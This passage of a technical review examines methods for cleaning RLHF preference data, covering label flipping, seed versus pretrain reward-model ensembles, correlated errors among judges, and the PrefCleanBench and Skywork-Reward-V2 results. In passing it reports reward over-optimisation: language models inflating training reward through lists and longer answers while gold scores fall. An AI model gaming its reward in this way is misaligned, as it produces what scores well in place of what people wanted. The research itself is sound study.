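Some researchers have since treated all negative margins as labeling errors. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed a method at Microsoft for directing a small amount of human annotation to the comparisons that a language model labels badly. They worried that errors in the public datasets would distort their results, because the errors "become intertwined with the hard-to-annotate samples" they wanted people to label. Citing the Fudan study, they trained a reward model on the full human data and flipped every label with a negative margin, which amounted to 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the Reddit summaries.

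To check the flips, they trained language models on both versions and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their outputs with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts for each dataset. The win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. They concluded that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. The HH-RLHF gain is better evidence than the Fudan study's 100-prompt tests because it comes from a larger sample and a judge from a different developer. Still, it shows that the judge chose the resulting answers more often, which could also happen if flipping had replaced unpopular preferences with popular ones.

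The flipped labels then served as the ground truth for all the paper's experiments, including as the "human" annotations. On HH-RLHF, the final reward model agreed with this ground truth 91.8% of the time. Crowdworkers agree with each other only 60% to 70% of the time, so this score suggests that the flips had removed much of the disagreement along with any errors. The paper's main claim is that its method matches full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the effort, but up to a quarter of the "human" labels in that comparison are the reverse of what people recorded.

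*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is more restrained, adjusting only the labels the model rejects and keeping the rest at full weight. With 10% to 30% of labels deliberately flipped, the resulting language model beat one trained on the unflipped data, so the method must have done more than undo the flips. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, the method can recover flipped labels only where the margin is large enough, and the required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. No method can avoid this limit with a single annotation per comparison. Recovering more labels requires several people to label the same comparison, and other researchers have collected such labels for part of HH-RLHF.

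## Ensembles that differ by seed and ensembles that differ by pretraining

The ten reward models that Wang and colleagues used to judge HH-RLHF were a seed ensemble. Training such an ensemble takes fairly little compute, because all the reward models start from the same pretrained language model. A pretrain ensemble takes far more, because each reward model starts from a language model that was pretrained separately, even if the pretraining runs differ only in random seed.

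A filter that drops a label when several models reject it relies on the models making different mistakes. The members of a seed ensemble get most of their language ability from the same pretraining, so they may well make the same mistakes.

### Does spread show where an ensemble is wrong?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members indicates when the ensemble is wrong. They copied one small language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned it on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each copy was trained on its own random half of those choices, so the members differed slightly more than they would in an ensemble that varied only the seed.

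A human label records one person's choice, so it can't show how far off a predicted probability is. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data and measured how far each prediction was from the known probability.

The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. If spread and error follow a joint normal distribution, a developer who used the 42-member ensemble to drop the tenth of comparisons with the highest spread would still keep about three quarters of the tenth with the largest errors. Dropping a tenth at random would keep 90% of them.

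Spread was also a poor guide to which comparisons people should label. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, each time picking one of 16 random candidates. Picking the candidate with the most disagreement did not improve accuracy significantly over picking at random. A similar method had helped Christiano and colleagues in about three quarters of their robot and game tasks, but their reward models had no shared pretraining.

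The ensemble's average prediction was well calibrated. When it gave a summary an 80% chance of winning, people chose that summary about 80% of the time. An ensemble can therefore estimate its overall error rate accurately even when disagreement among its members does little to identify which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining caused this, and suggested using several smaller language models pretrained separately. They thought that a seed ensemble with thousands of members might also work. They studied only summaries.

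### Five pretrainings and twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the suggested experiment. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, each with a different seed. The seed determined a model's starting weights and which part of the same web corpus it was trained on, since no model was trained on the whole corpus. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

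On new comparisons like those in their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on both preference datasets. They differed more when ranking new responses from a language model. The table shows how often two reward models ranked the same response first out of 2 or 16, depending on whether they came from the same pretraining run.

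| Task and model size | Accuracy | Best of 2, shared pretraining | Best of 2, separate | Best of 16, shared pretraining | Best of 16, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 65.8% | 90% | 81% | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 69.3% | 89% | 78% | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 71.4% | 86% | 78% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 66.7% | 89% | 81% | 62% | 41% |
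| Helpfulness, 770M | 68.5% | 87% | 81% | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 69.2% | 86% | 81% | 55% | 44% |

Two reward models with separate pretraining chose different favourites from 16 responses more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining agreed more often, but the difference was smaller at larger sizes. On helpfulness, it shrank from 21 percentage points at the smallest size to 11 at the largest. The advantage of separate pretraining might therefore be smaller for today's reward models, many of which are larger than the largest tested here.

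The scores show the same pattern as the choices. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the summary it scored highest out of 64, it scored that summary 2.2 points above the average one. Models in the same seed ensemble, which share its pretraining, put the difference at 2.0 points, nearly 90% of the first model's figure. Models with other pretrainings put it at 1.7 points, about three quarters of that figure.

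Disagreement grew as the text moved further from the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to summarize Reddit posts, and periodically had the reward models rank five new summaries of each post. The average rank correlation between reward models fell during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. It was substantially lower between reward models that were pretrained separately.

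### What the extra diversity bought

To test whether this diversity was useful, Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to pick the response with the highest mean score from 64 summaries or 32 helpful replies. A larger reward model then compared each choice with an ordinary response from the starting language model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the chosen response won.

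| Task and model size | Single reward model | Seed ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The seed ensembles achieved 38% to 70% of the pretrain ensembles' gain over a single model. The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. In evaluations by PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, the pretrain ensemble still did better than the seed ensemble on summaries, but the two did not differ significantly on helpfulness.

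During reinforcement learning, the language model's training reward sometimes rose while its score from the larger reward model fell. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with seed ensembles, and only at the smallest size with pretrain ensembles.

Separate pretraining did not remove every shared error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble's mean score. In the human data, lists were no more common among preferred responses than rejected ones. On a second task, summarization, the summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. Separate pretraining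 hardly helped there, perhaps because every model rewarded the same simple strategy.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Far from that data, all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If an annotator preferred a short, direct answer to a long list, such an ensemble might reject the label unanimously and with little spread, so the label would look like a clear error.

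### Raw scores exaggerate the diversity of a seed ensemble

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. This does not establish that a seed alone creates plenty of diversity, because scores for a single response can differ by a constant that cancels out in the margin between two responses. The ten models might still have agreed on which of two answers was better, and by how much.

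The spread in this ensemble was useful for a different purpose. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 80 times against the ensemble's mean score, and a larger reward model scored 29% of the resulting models below the starting model. When they scaled the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the ensemble's variance, only 5% scored below it. The average result hardly changed. Scaling the penalty may also have made it stronger overall, which would keep the models closer to the starting model even if the variance carried no information about errors.

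### Three voters that share their mistakes

Brodley and Friedl's consensus filter drops only 2.7% of good labels if its three models are each wrong 30% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that on a share s of comparisons the three models act as one, either all right or all wrong, and that they err independently on the rest. With e for the error rate, a unanimous vote then:

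- drops a good label with probability s·e + (1 − s)·e³
- catches a bad label with probability s·(1 − e) + (1 − s)·(1 − e)³

At s = 0.8 and e = 0.3, the first formula gives 0.24 + 0.0054, so the filter drops about 24.5% of good labels. For 1,000 labels of which 100 are bad, different degrees of sharing give these results:

| Share of comparisons on which the models act as one | Good labels dropped | Bad labels dropped | Bad labels as a share of those dropped |
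|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 34 | 59% |
| 50% | 147 | 52 | 26% |
| 80% | 221 | 63 | 22% |
| 100% (a single model) | 270 | 70 | 21% |

When three models share 80% of their verdicts, their unanimous vote is almost the same filter as one model. A developer who reads in a data report that three reward models rejected every dropped label would probably expect results closer to the first row. Adding voters hardly helps, since ten models that share 80% of their verdicts still drop 24% of good labels and catch slightly fewer bad ones than three do.

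A formula that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took as their starting point makes it possible to estimate s for real models. It compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracies a₁ and a₂:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

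When two models choose between two responses, they agree if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate therefore agree on 82% of questions, so high agreement alone is weak evidence that their errors are related. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. If the models are equally accurate and behave as in the calculation above, κ equals s.

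Eisenstein and colleagues' accuracies and best-of-2 choices give a κ of 0.66 to 0.79 for reward models that share pretraining and 0.46 to 0.58 for models pretrained separately. By this estimate, a seed ensemble is closest to the 80% row of the table and a pretrain ensemble to the 50% row. Separate pretraining would then keep about a third of the good labels that a seed ensemble's unanimous vote drops, but also some of the bad ones.

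These estimates are rough because the accuracies and the choices come from different pairs of responses. The accuracies also count annotators' mistakes as model errors. If the models are actually wrong only 20% of the time, κ falls to between 0.56 and 0.70 for shared pretraining and between 0.31 and 0.41 for separate pretraining. The calculation assumes that shared errors are spread evenly over all comparisons. If they are concentrated on hard comparisons, as seems likely, a unanimous vote will do most of its damage there.

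### Diversity can make a spread rule worse

When a label can be rejected only by unanimous vote, a more diverse ensemble protects unusual comparisons, because one dissenting model is enough to keep the label. Diversity has the opposite effect under the spread rule, which drops comparisons on which the models disagree. A more diverse ensemble disagrees most on unfamiliar text, so a filter on mutual agreement will remove more shifted comparisons if a pretrain ensemble replaces a seed ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test a data filter, but this prediction follows from where their models diverged.

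Filtering by agreement can remove a much larger share of shifted comparisons than of familiar ones. In an invented dataset, a tenth of the comparisons are shifted, and a rule drops the tenth of all comparisons with the largest spread among five models, whatever the quality of the labels. If the models' margins are normally distributed around a common value and typically spread 20% more widely on shifted comparisons than on familiar ones, the rule removes 23% of the shifted comparisons. If they spread twice as widely, it removes 64% of the shifted comparisons and 4% of the familiar ones.

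A fixed threshold causes a related problem. A developer who chose u = 2 for a seed ensemble and kept it after switching to a more diverse one would drop more data, especially unfamiliar text.

Losing shifted comparisons could be harmful because reinforcement learning moves a language model towards text unlike the original preference data, and these comparisons may contain the only human judgements about such text. However, Gleave and Irving found that training on comparisons with high spread improved a reward model no more than training on random ones. They measured spread with an ensemble whose members differed almost only by seed, and chose comparisons from the same kind of data as the test set, so their result is only weak evidence about shifted comparisons. A developer could avoid the problem by using spread to choose which comparisons people should reread, which costs money but doesn't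 automatically remove unfamiliar text.

### How different are the available models?

Most developers can't pretrain five language models, but they can download reward models from several organisations and use them as a committee. Such a committee may be less varied than it looks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. If a developer picked three of those 20 at random, all three would come from the group of 16 about half the time, and at least two would 91% of the time. The count dates from 2025, so a committee of newer models might be more or less varied.

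Language models in general also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer:

| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
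| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Typical pairs that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, so choosing models with different developers and architectures removes only part of the overlap. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for developer and architecture. Filling a committee with the highest-scoring models may therefore select for shared mistakes.

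Some relationships between models are also not publicly known. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

These rates apply only indirectly to preference data. When a comparison has two possible labels, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. For a filter, the important rate is how often both models are wrong on the same comparison. Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't capture this because it is calculated only on questions that both models got wrong.

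Goel and colleagues' measure does include it. They extended κ to use the probabilities that models give each option, and applied it to 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which can also serve as the base of a reward model, as in Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble. In a preliminary analysis, changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to make models differ.

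Neither of these two studies measured reward models, and factual questions differ from preferences. Kim and colleagues came closer to preferences when they asked 20 language models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings typically correlated with one another at about 0.65. But Kim and colleagues had supplied the human ratings themselves, and they acknowledged that such ratings are subjective. If a human rating was eccentric, all the models would deviate from it in the same direction without being wrong. Similarly, when a committee of reward models unanimously rejects a preference label, the models may share an error, or the label may be eccentric.

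Some of this doubt remains even for factual questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its language models answered wrongly. Each question had nine wrong options, yet on some of them every model chose the same one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models answered six of the questions wrongly, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both gave it with high confidence. The sample is small, and not every test for shared errors reached statistical significance. The paper suggests that the possible causes are shared training biases, common misconceptions or flaws in the questions. A flawed question is effectively a label error in the benchmark, in which case the unanimous models may be right.

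Shared errors also affect the tests that developers use to check a filter. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. A language model's confirmation that the dropped labels were wrong is therefore weaker evidence if that model tends to make the same mistakes as the committee.

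Similarity between models also matters when a filter flips labels instead of dropping them, because the next reward model then trains on labels chosen by the old ones. Goel and colleagues trained stronger language models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the weaker models. A new reward model may therefore learn little from the labels of an ensemble built on its own base model.

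### Forcing members apart without new pretraining

Some researchers have tried to get diversity with less compute by adding a term to the training loss that pushes an ensemble's members apart. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, started with LoRA, which freezes a language model's weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to those weights. Five reward models can share one large model and differ only in these additions. Zhai and colleagues found that random starting values alone did not make the members different enough.

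Their diversity term stacks one matrix from each member into a larger matrix A and rewards a high value of

‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in separate directions. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and it stops the term from growing just because the weights do. Suppose each of five members contributes a single row of length 1. The ratio is then 1 if the rows are identical and √5, or about 2.2, if they are all at right angles.

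With Llama 2 and the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF, accuracy was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% with the diversity term. For a smaller model on Reddit summaries, accuracy was 69.7% with or without the term. The diversity term changed the spread more than the accuracy. As reinforcement learning moved a language model away from its starting point, the plain ensemble's spread rose quickly and then no longer separated good summaries from those of an over-trained model, while the diverse ensemble's spread rose gradually throughout.

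This improves the detection of unfamiliar text, but the term acts on the weights, and members with different weights can still produce similar margins. All five also share the same frozen model, so they probably keep many of the errors from its pretraining. Zhai and colleagues compared their method with a plain LoRA ensemble but not with a pretrain ensemble. Even with the diverse ensemble, training a language model on the mean score alone led to severe over-optimisation. Subtracting a penalty for spread prevented this, but Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be too large for good responses that are slightly unfamiliar. Filtering data by spread would probably also be too strict with such responses.

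*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty under the same conditions. Two were ensembles, one made of several small networks on top of a frozen language model and the other of several sets of LoRA matrices. A term in the small networks' loss kept each one near its own random starting weights, to preserve their differences. The third method randomly switched off parts of a single model, and the fourth calculated the uncertainty of a single final layer mathematically.

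Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. A cautious filter could use the same test and drop a label only when the model confidently predicts the opposite preference. *RewardUQ* evaluated the methods on RewardBench, where one response is verifiably better, so each confident error there is a case where such a filter would drop a correct label. The paper's main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors.

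No method was best in every comparison. The language model's size and prior training mattered most, though gains diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. *RewardUQ* therefore recommends starting from such a model, and the ones it tested came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. This is sensible for a single developer, but if many do it, their reward models will share a base model and much of their preference training, so a committee drawn from them will be less diverse. Each ensemble in *RewardUQ* also starts from one base model, so the comparison does not show whether adding a base model from a second pretraining run would have helped more than any of the four methods.

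## A benchmark of thirteen ways to clean preference data

Eisenstein and colleagues found that a pretrain ensemble picks better responses than a seed ensemble, but they didn't use either one to filter data. The closest thing to a test of the two as filters is PrefCleanBench, in which Yeh and Li cleaned the same four datasets with a seed ensemble and with a committee of public reward models. Of the benchmark's thirteen methods, six use reward models, two ask GPT-4o to score both responses, and five use rules of thumb based on features such as the prompt's complexity.

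### Eight seeds and six public models

The seed ensemble is adapted from the ten-model study of HH-RLHF. Yeh and Li trained eight language models on the target dataset with direct preference optimisation, varying only the random seed. These models have no separate output for scores, so a response's score is how much more probable training made it. They averaged the eight margins and reported whichever of four cutoffs, from the lowest 10% to the lowest 40%, worked best. As in the earlier study, they used the models to check labels from the models' own training data.

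The committee consists of six reward models chosen from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. The majority filter rejects a label only when at least four of them do, so a three-three tie keeps the label. Three members are built on Gemma-2-27B and three on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. If the three Gemma models always voted alike, one more vote would be enough to reject a label. Cleaning HH-RLHF with the committee took under 6 hours on four GPUs, compared with up to 16 hours for training and running the seed ensemble.

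Each filter has a version that removes the suspect comparisons and one that flips their labels. In the main experiment, Yeh and Li first trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses in the cleaned data, then trained it on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation. A flipped label therefore changes both which response the model imitates and which one it learns to prefer.

They judged the results in two ways. A reward model from outside the committee, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored the trained model's responses to test prompts. GPT-4o compared responses to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data. The table gives the average reward:

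| Filter | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Seed ensemble, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Seed ensemble, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Majority of committee, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority of committee, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
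| Whole committee, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |

Removal by majority vote gave the highest average reward of all thirteen methods on every dataset. Removal by the seed ensemble helped a little on three datasets and hurt on UltraFeedback. Even these results overstate its benefit, because Yeh and Li picked the removal rate after seeing the results. Across the four removal rates and four datasets, it did better than no cleaning in only 6 of 16 cases.

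### How much of this is chance

Yeh and Li give no error bars, but their results at different removal rates suggest that chance affects the scores a lot. On HelpSteer2, removing the 10% of comparisons with the lowest margins lowered the average reward from 6.51 to 5.66, while removing the lowest 20% left it at 6.53. It's hard to see why removing the most suspect tenth would lower the reward by 0.85 points and removing the next tenth as well would restore it. An earlier paper from the same group, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), trained the same base model on unfiltered HH-RLHF with the same method and scored it with the same reward model. That model scored 5.30, compared with 6.00 in the benchmark. The seed ensemble's gain on HH-RLHF is only half that difference.

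The majority filter has better support because Yeh and Li tested it in many settings. They repeated the test with seven other preference-training methods, and the filter raised average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. Results were less consistent with four other base models. Average reward rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF with all four, changed by about 0.1 or less on UltraFeedback, and fell on HelpSteer2 with three of the four. So the filter seems to help on two datasets and do little on the other two.

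HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF both contain many harmful requests. As in the ten-model study, part of the gain on these datasets may come from removing labels that favoured a helpful answer over a refusal.

The filters differ less clearly in GPT-4o's comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the model trained after majority removal won or tied 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for the seed ensemble. On UltraFeedback, the seed ensemble led by 68.0% to 65.0%. Majority removal led by 10.5 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 11.5 on HelpSteer2. With 200 prompts, a gap of less than about 9 points could easily be due to chance. These rates also count ties as successes, so a model no better than the original would score above 50%, or 65% if 30% of the comparisons were ties.

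### Results that count against the committee

The strangest results in the table are for unanimous voting on PKU-SafeRLHF. A majority rejects any label that all six models reject, so the unanimous filter removes a subset of what the majority filter removes. Yet removing only this subset cut the average reward from 6.3 to 3.3, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.5. If both results are due to the data, the comparisons with labels that all six models rejected were worth keeping, and those with four or five votes against them were very harmful.

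This would be odd, and Yeh and Li don't explain it. Two other reward models also gave the unanimous filter's result a low score, so the low score isn't specific to one judge. Three of the four voting filters ended up near 3.2 on this dataset, which suggests that training can end in one of two quite different outcomes. Since the prompts are mostly harmful, the outcomes might be a model that usually refuses and one that usually complies, but that is a guess. Repeating the runs with new seeds would show whether the choice of data determines the outcome.

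On HelpSteer2, the majority filter greatly reduced average reward when used with contrastive preference optimisation, a training method related to direct preference optimisation. The average was 6.920 without cleaning and 4.305 with it. But GPT-4o judged that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 70.5% of the time, so the two measures disagree on whether cleaning helped.

### Removing labels or flipping them

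Five of the benchmark's methods come in both a removal and a flipping version, which gives 20 direct comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher average reward in 16 of them. Yeh and Li's explanation is that flipping fixes only labels that the annotator got the wrong way round. If both responses are bad, the model learns little from either label, and if the original label was right, flipping it adds an error.

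To see what the majority filter was flagging, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons it flagged and 50 that it kept. The kept ones tended to have a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions that gave no product data, and the responses were usually generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Most comparisons with such poor prompts are probably near-ties, so on this dataset the filter may mainly be a crude detector of bad prompts. Yeh and Li give no counts and don't say whether the readers knew which comparisons the filter had flagged.

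Removal usually beat flipping, but it had no clear advantage when the vote was unanimous. In that case flipping did better on two datasets and worse on two. This makes sense if a label that every model rejects is more likely to be a mistake. In the 2024 study, three people reread a sample of the HH-RLHF labels that a whole committee had rejected, and they mostly agreed with the models. Flipping also beat removal on HH-RLHF for both kinds of vote. The evidence for removal therefore comes mostly from the other three datasets and from filters that flag more than the clearest errors.

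### Diversity is only one of the differences

Yeh and Li conclude that several judges are better than one because a varied committee is less exposed to the biases of any single model. But besides being more varied than the seed ensemble, their committee includes some much larger models, its members were trained mostly on other datasets, and it removes a different number of comparisons.

The 2024 study separates some of these differences on HH-RLHF. Yeh and colleagues used eight public reward models there, and tried a single public model and a seed ensemble as well:

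| Who rejects the label | Share of labels affected | Average reward, remove | Average reward, flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| All eight public models | 7% | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| At least five of the eight | 26% | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| One public model | not reported | 7.22 | 6.96 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 6.53 | 5.86 |
| Seed ensemble | 10% | 5.80 | 5.41 |

One public model did about as well as the committee of eight when both removed data. It was the committee member whose scores best matched the HH-RLHF labels, so a developer picking a member at random might do worse. But if a single model can produce nearly the whole gain, the committee's variety can't be the main cause. The single model and the committee both came from outside and were trained on other preference data.

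They were not wholly outside, however, because ArmoRM, a member of both committees, had trained partly on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and an earlier release of PKU-SafeRLHF. Its training data therefore included some of the labels it was voting on, or closely related ones. Cross-validation would have tested the seed ensemble more fairly, but neither study used it.

The amount of data removed also seems to matter in the 2024 figures. The seed ensemble removed 10% and did slightly better than the unanimous committee, which removed 7%. The committee did better only when it removed 26%. If the benchmark's six-model majority also rejected around a quarter of HH-RLHF, its score of 7.3 is best compared with the seed ensemble's 5.9 at 20% removal and 6.3 at 30%. The number of comparisons removed would then not explain the committee's lead on this dataset. There is no such estimate for the other three datasets,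 because Yeh and Li don't report how many comparisons the votes removed.

Their explanation of why the committee beat GPT-4o doesn't quite work either. They read 100 HH-RLHF comparisons on which the two filters differed and found that the responses were usually of similar quality. They argue that a single judge removes such a comparison about half the time, whereas a committee gives it mixed votes and is more likely to remove it. But if six models each vote at random, four or more reject the label only 22 times in 64, or 34%. The committee should therefore remove fewer near-ties than a single judge, unless its members share a tendency to reject the label or GPT-4o often keeps comparisons because it gives both responses the same score.

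### A judge that resembles the committee

Average reward also measures agreement between models. Filtering by committee keeps the comparisons whose chosen responses tend to score well with public reward models, so a language model trained on them should learn to write such responses. Another public reward model then scores its output. If the committee and the scoring model both rate, say, long and cautious answers highly, the committee's filter will look better than it is. The seed ensemble benefits less from this overlap because it learned the preferences of the target dataset's own annotators.

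Yeh and Li checked their results with two more reward models as judges. The majority filter beat no cleaning in seven of eight cases, while removal by the seed ensemble did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets according to both judges. But one of these judges comes from the same developer as a committee member and uses the same method. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and report high agreement, but don't give the figure.

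### No filter faced random removal

Removing a quarter of the data also shortens training if the model still makes one pass through what is left. Less data or shorter training could change the result, regardless of which comparisons were removed. The standard check is to remove the same number of comparisons at random and train again, but the benchmark does not include this test.

Two of the benchmark's rules of thumb come close to a random control because they ignore the labels, although they do select for better prompts. One keeps the 6,000 prompts to which a tagging model assigns the most topics and intentions, and the other keeps 6,000 prompts with varied tags. On HH-RLHF, this discards around 96% of the data and cuts preference training from about 2,500 steps to fewer than 100. Even so, the rule for variety beat removal by the seed ensemble on all four datasets, with 6.77 against 6.33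 on HH-RLHF and 7.17 against 6.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF. If a filter that doesn't use the labels can beat one built to find bad labels, a rise in average reward is poor evidence that a filter has found bad labels.

Without a random control, a filter can seem to work even when deleting the same number of examples at random would work better. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter for ordinary fine-tuning data that drops examples forecast to make a model misbehave. The filter reduced misbehaviour on all four models tested. On three of them, the study also deleted 244 of 1,000 examples at random, the same number the filter removed. The filter beat random deletion on two models but lost to it on GPT-4.1, and lost again there when the forecaster made a second, independent selection.

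At least one agreement filter has beaten a random selection of the same size. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model, Qwen3-8B, score 54,236 responses separately for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. They kept the 3.45% whose three scores were close together and either all high or all low. A model trained on this selection scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, averaged over four seeds, compared with 7.10 for a random selection of the same size and 7.05 for the full set. The benefit therefore came from which responses they kept. The model had scored 7.41 before this training, so the filter mostly prevented training from lowering the score and added only a modest improvement.

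It is less clear that agreement produced it. The paper reports that a limit of 2.5 on the variance of the three scores removed more than half of the responses that had passed the other thresholds. But three scores all between 7 and 10, or all between 1 and 4, have a variance of at most 2, or 3 by the sample formula, so the limit should have removed few responses or none. Yao and colleagues also found that scoring with Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini instead changed more than a quarter of the selection but lowered the MT-Bench score by at most 0.05.

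The experiment also illustrates the problem with using a judge related to the models that filtered the data. When labels came from the Qwen family, which had done the filtering, even the model trained on the random selection beat the starting model 78% of the time. But it did worse than the starting model on MT-Bench, which GPT-4o scored.

### Errors that the benchmark can't count

Yeh and Li say their evaluation can't measure how many bad labels a filter misses or how many good ones it flags, because nobody knows which labels are right. They also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, a loss their scores can't measure either. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* similarly criticizes studies that select data with outside reward models for rarely checking whether each selected comparison is beneficial. It instead estimates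 each comparison's influence on validation data, much as Feldman and Zhang did for images.

Yeh and Li suggest a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. A rough estimate of the share of removed labels that were correct would take much less work. If two or three people reread 50 randomly chosen removed examples without knowing the recorded labels, and found 30% of those labels correct, the true share would probably lie between about 17% and 43%. With 400 examples, the range would narrow to about 26% to 34%.

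## Filtering forty million comparisons with a human-verified reward model

Unlike Yeh and Li's benchmark, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports how often people agreed with a filter's decisions. This may be the largest agreement filter anyone has described. Researchers at Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, named the collection SynPref-40M, and kept 26 million to train reward models. They published the work at ICLR in 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

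Over 99% of the comparisons contain prompts or responses written by language models. The first stage covered about a million comparisons, including every one that people had originally labelled, and an automatic second stage handled the other 39 million. Only the first stage could therefore have discarded an annotator's sincere minority view, though a label rejected in the second stage may still match what some people want.

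### Stage one: more data where the model fails

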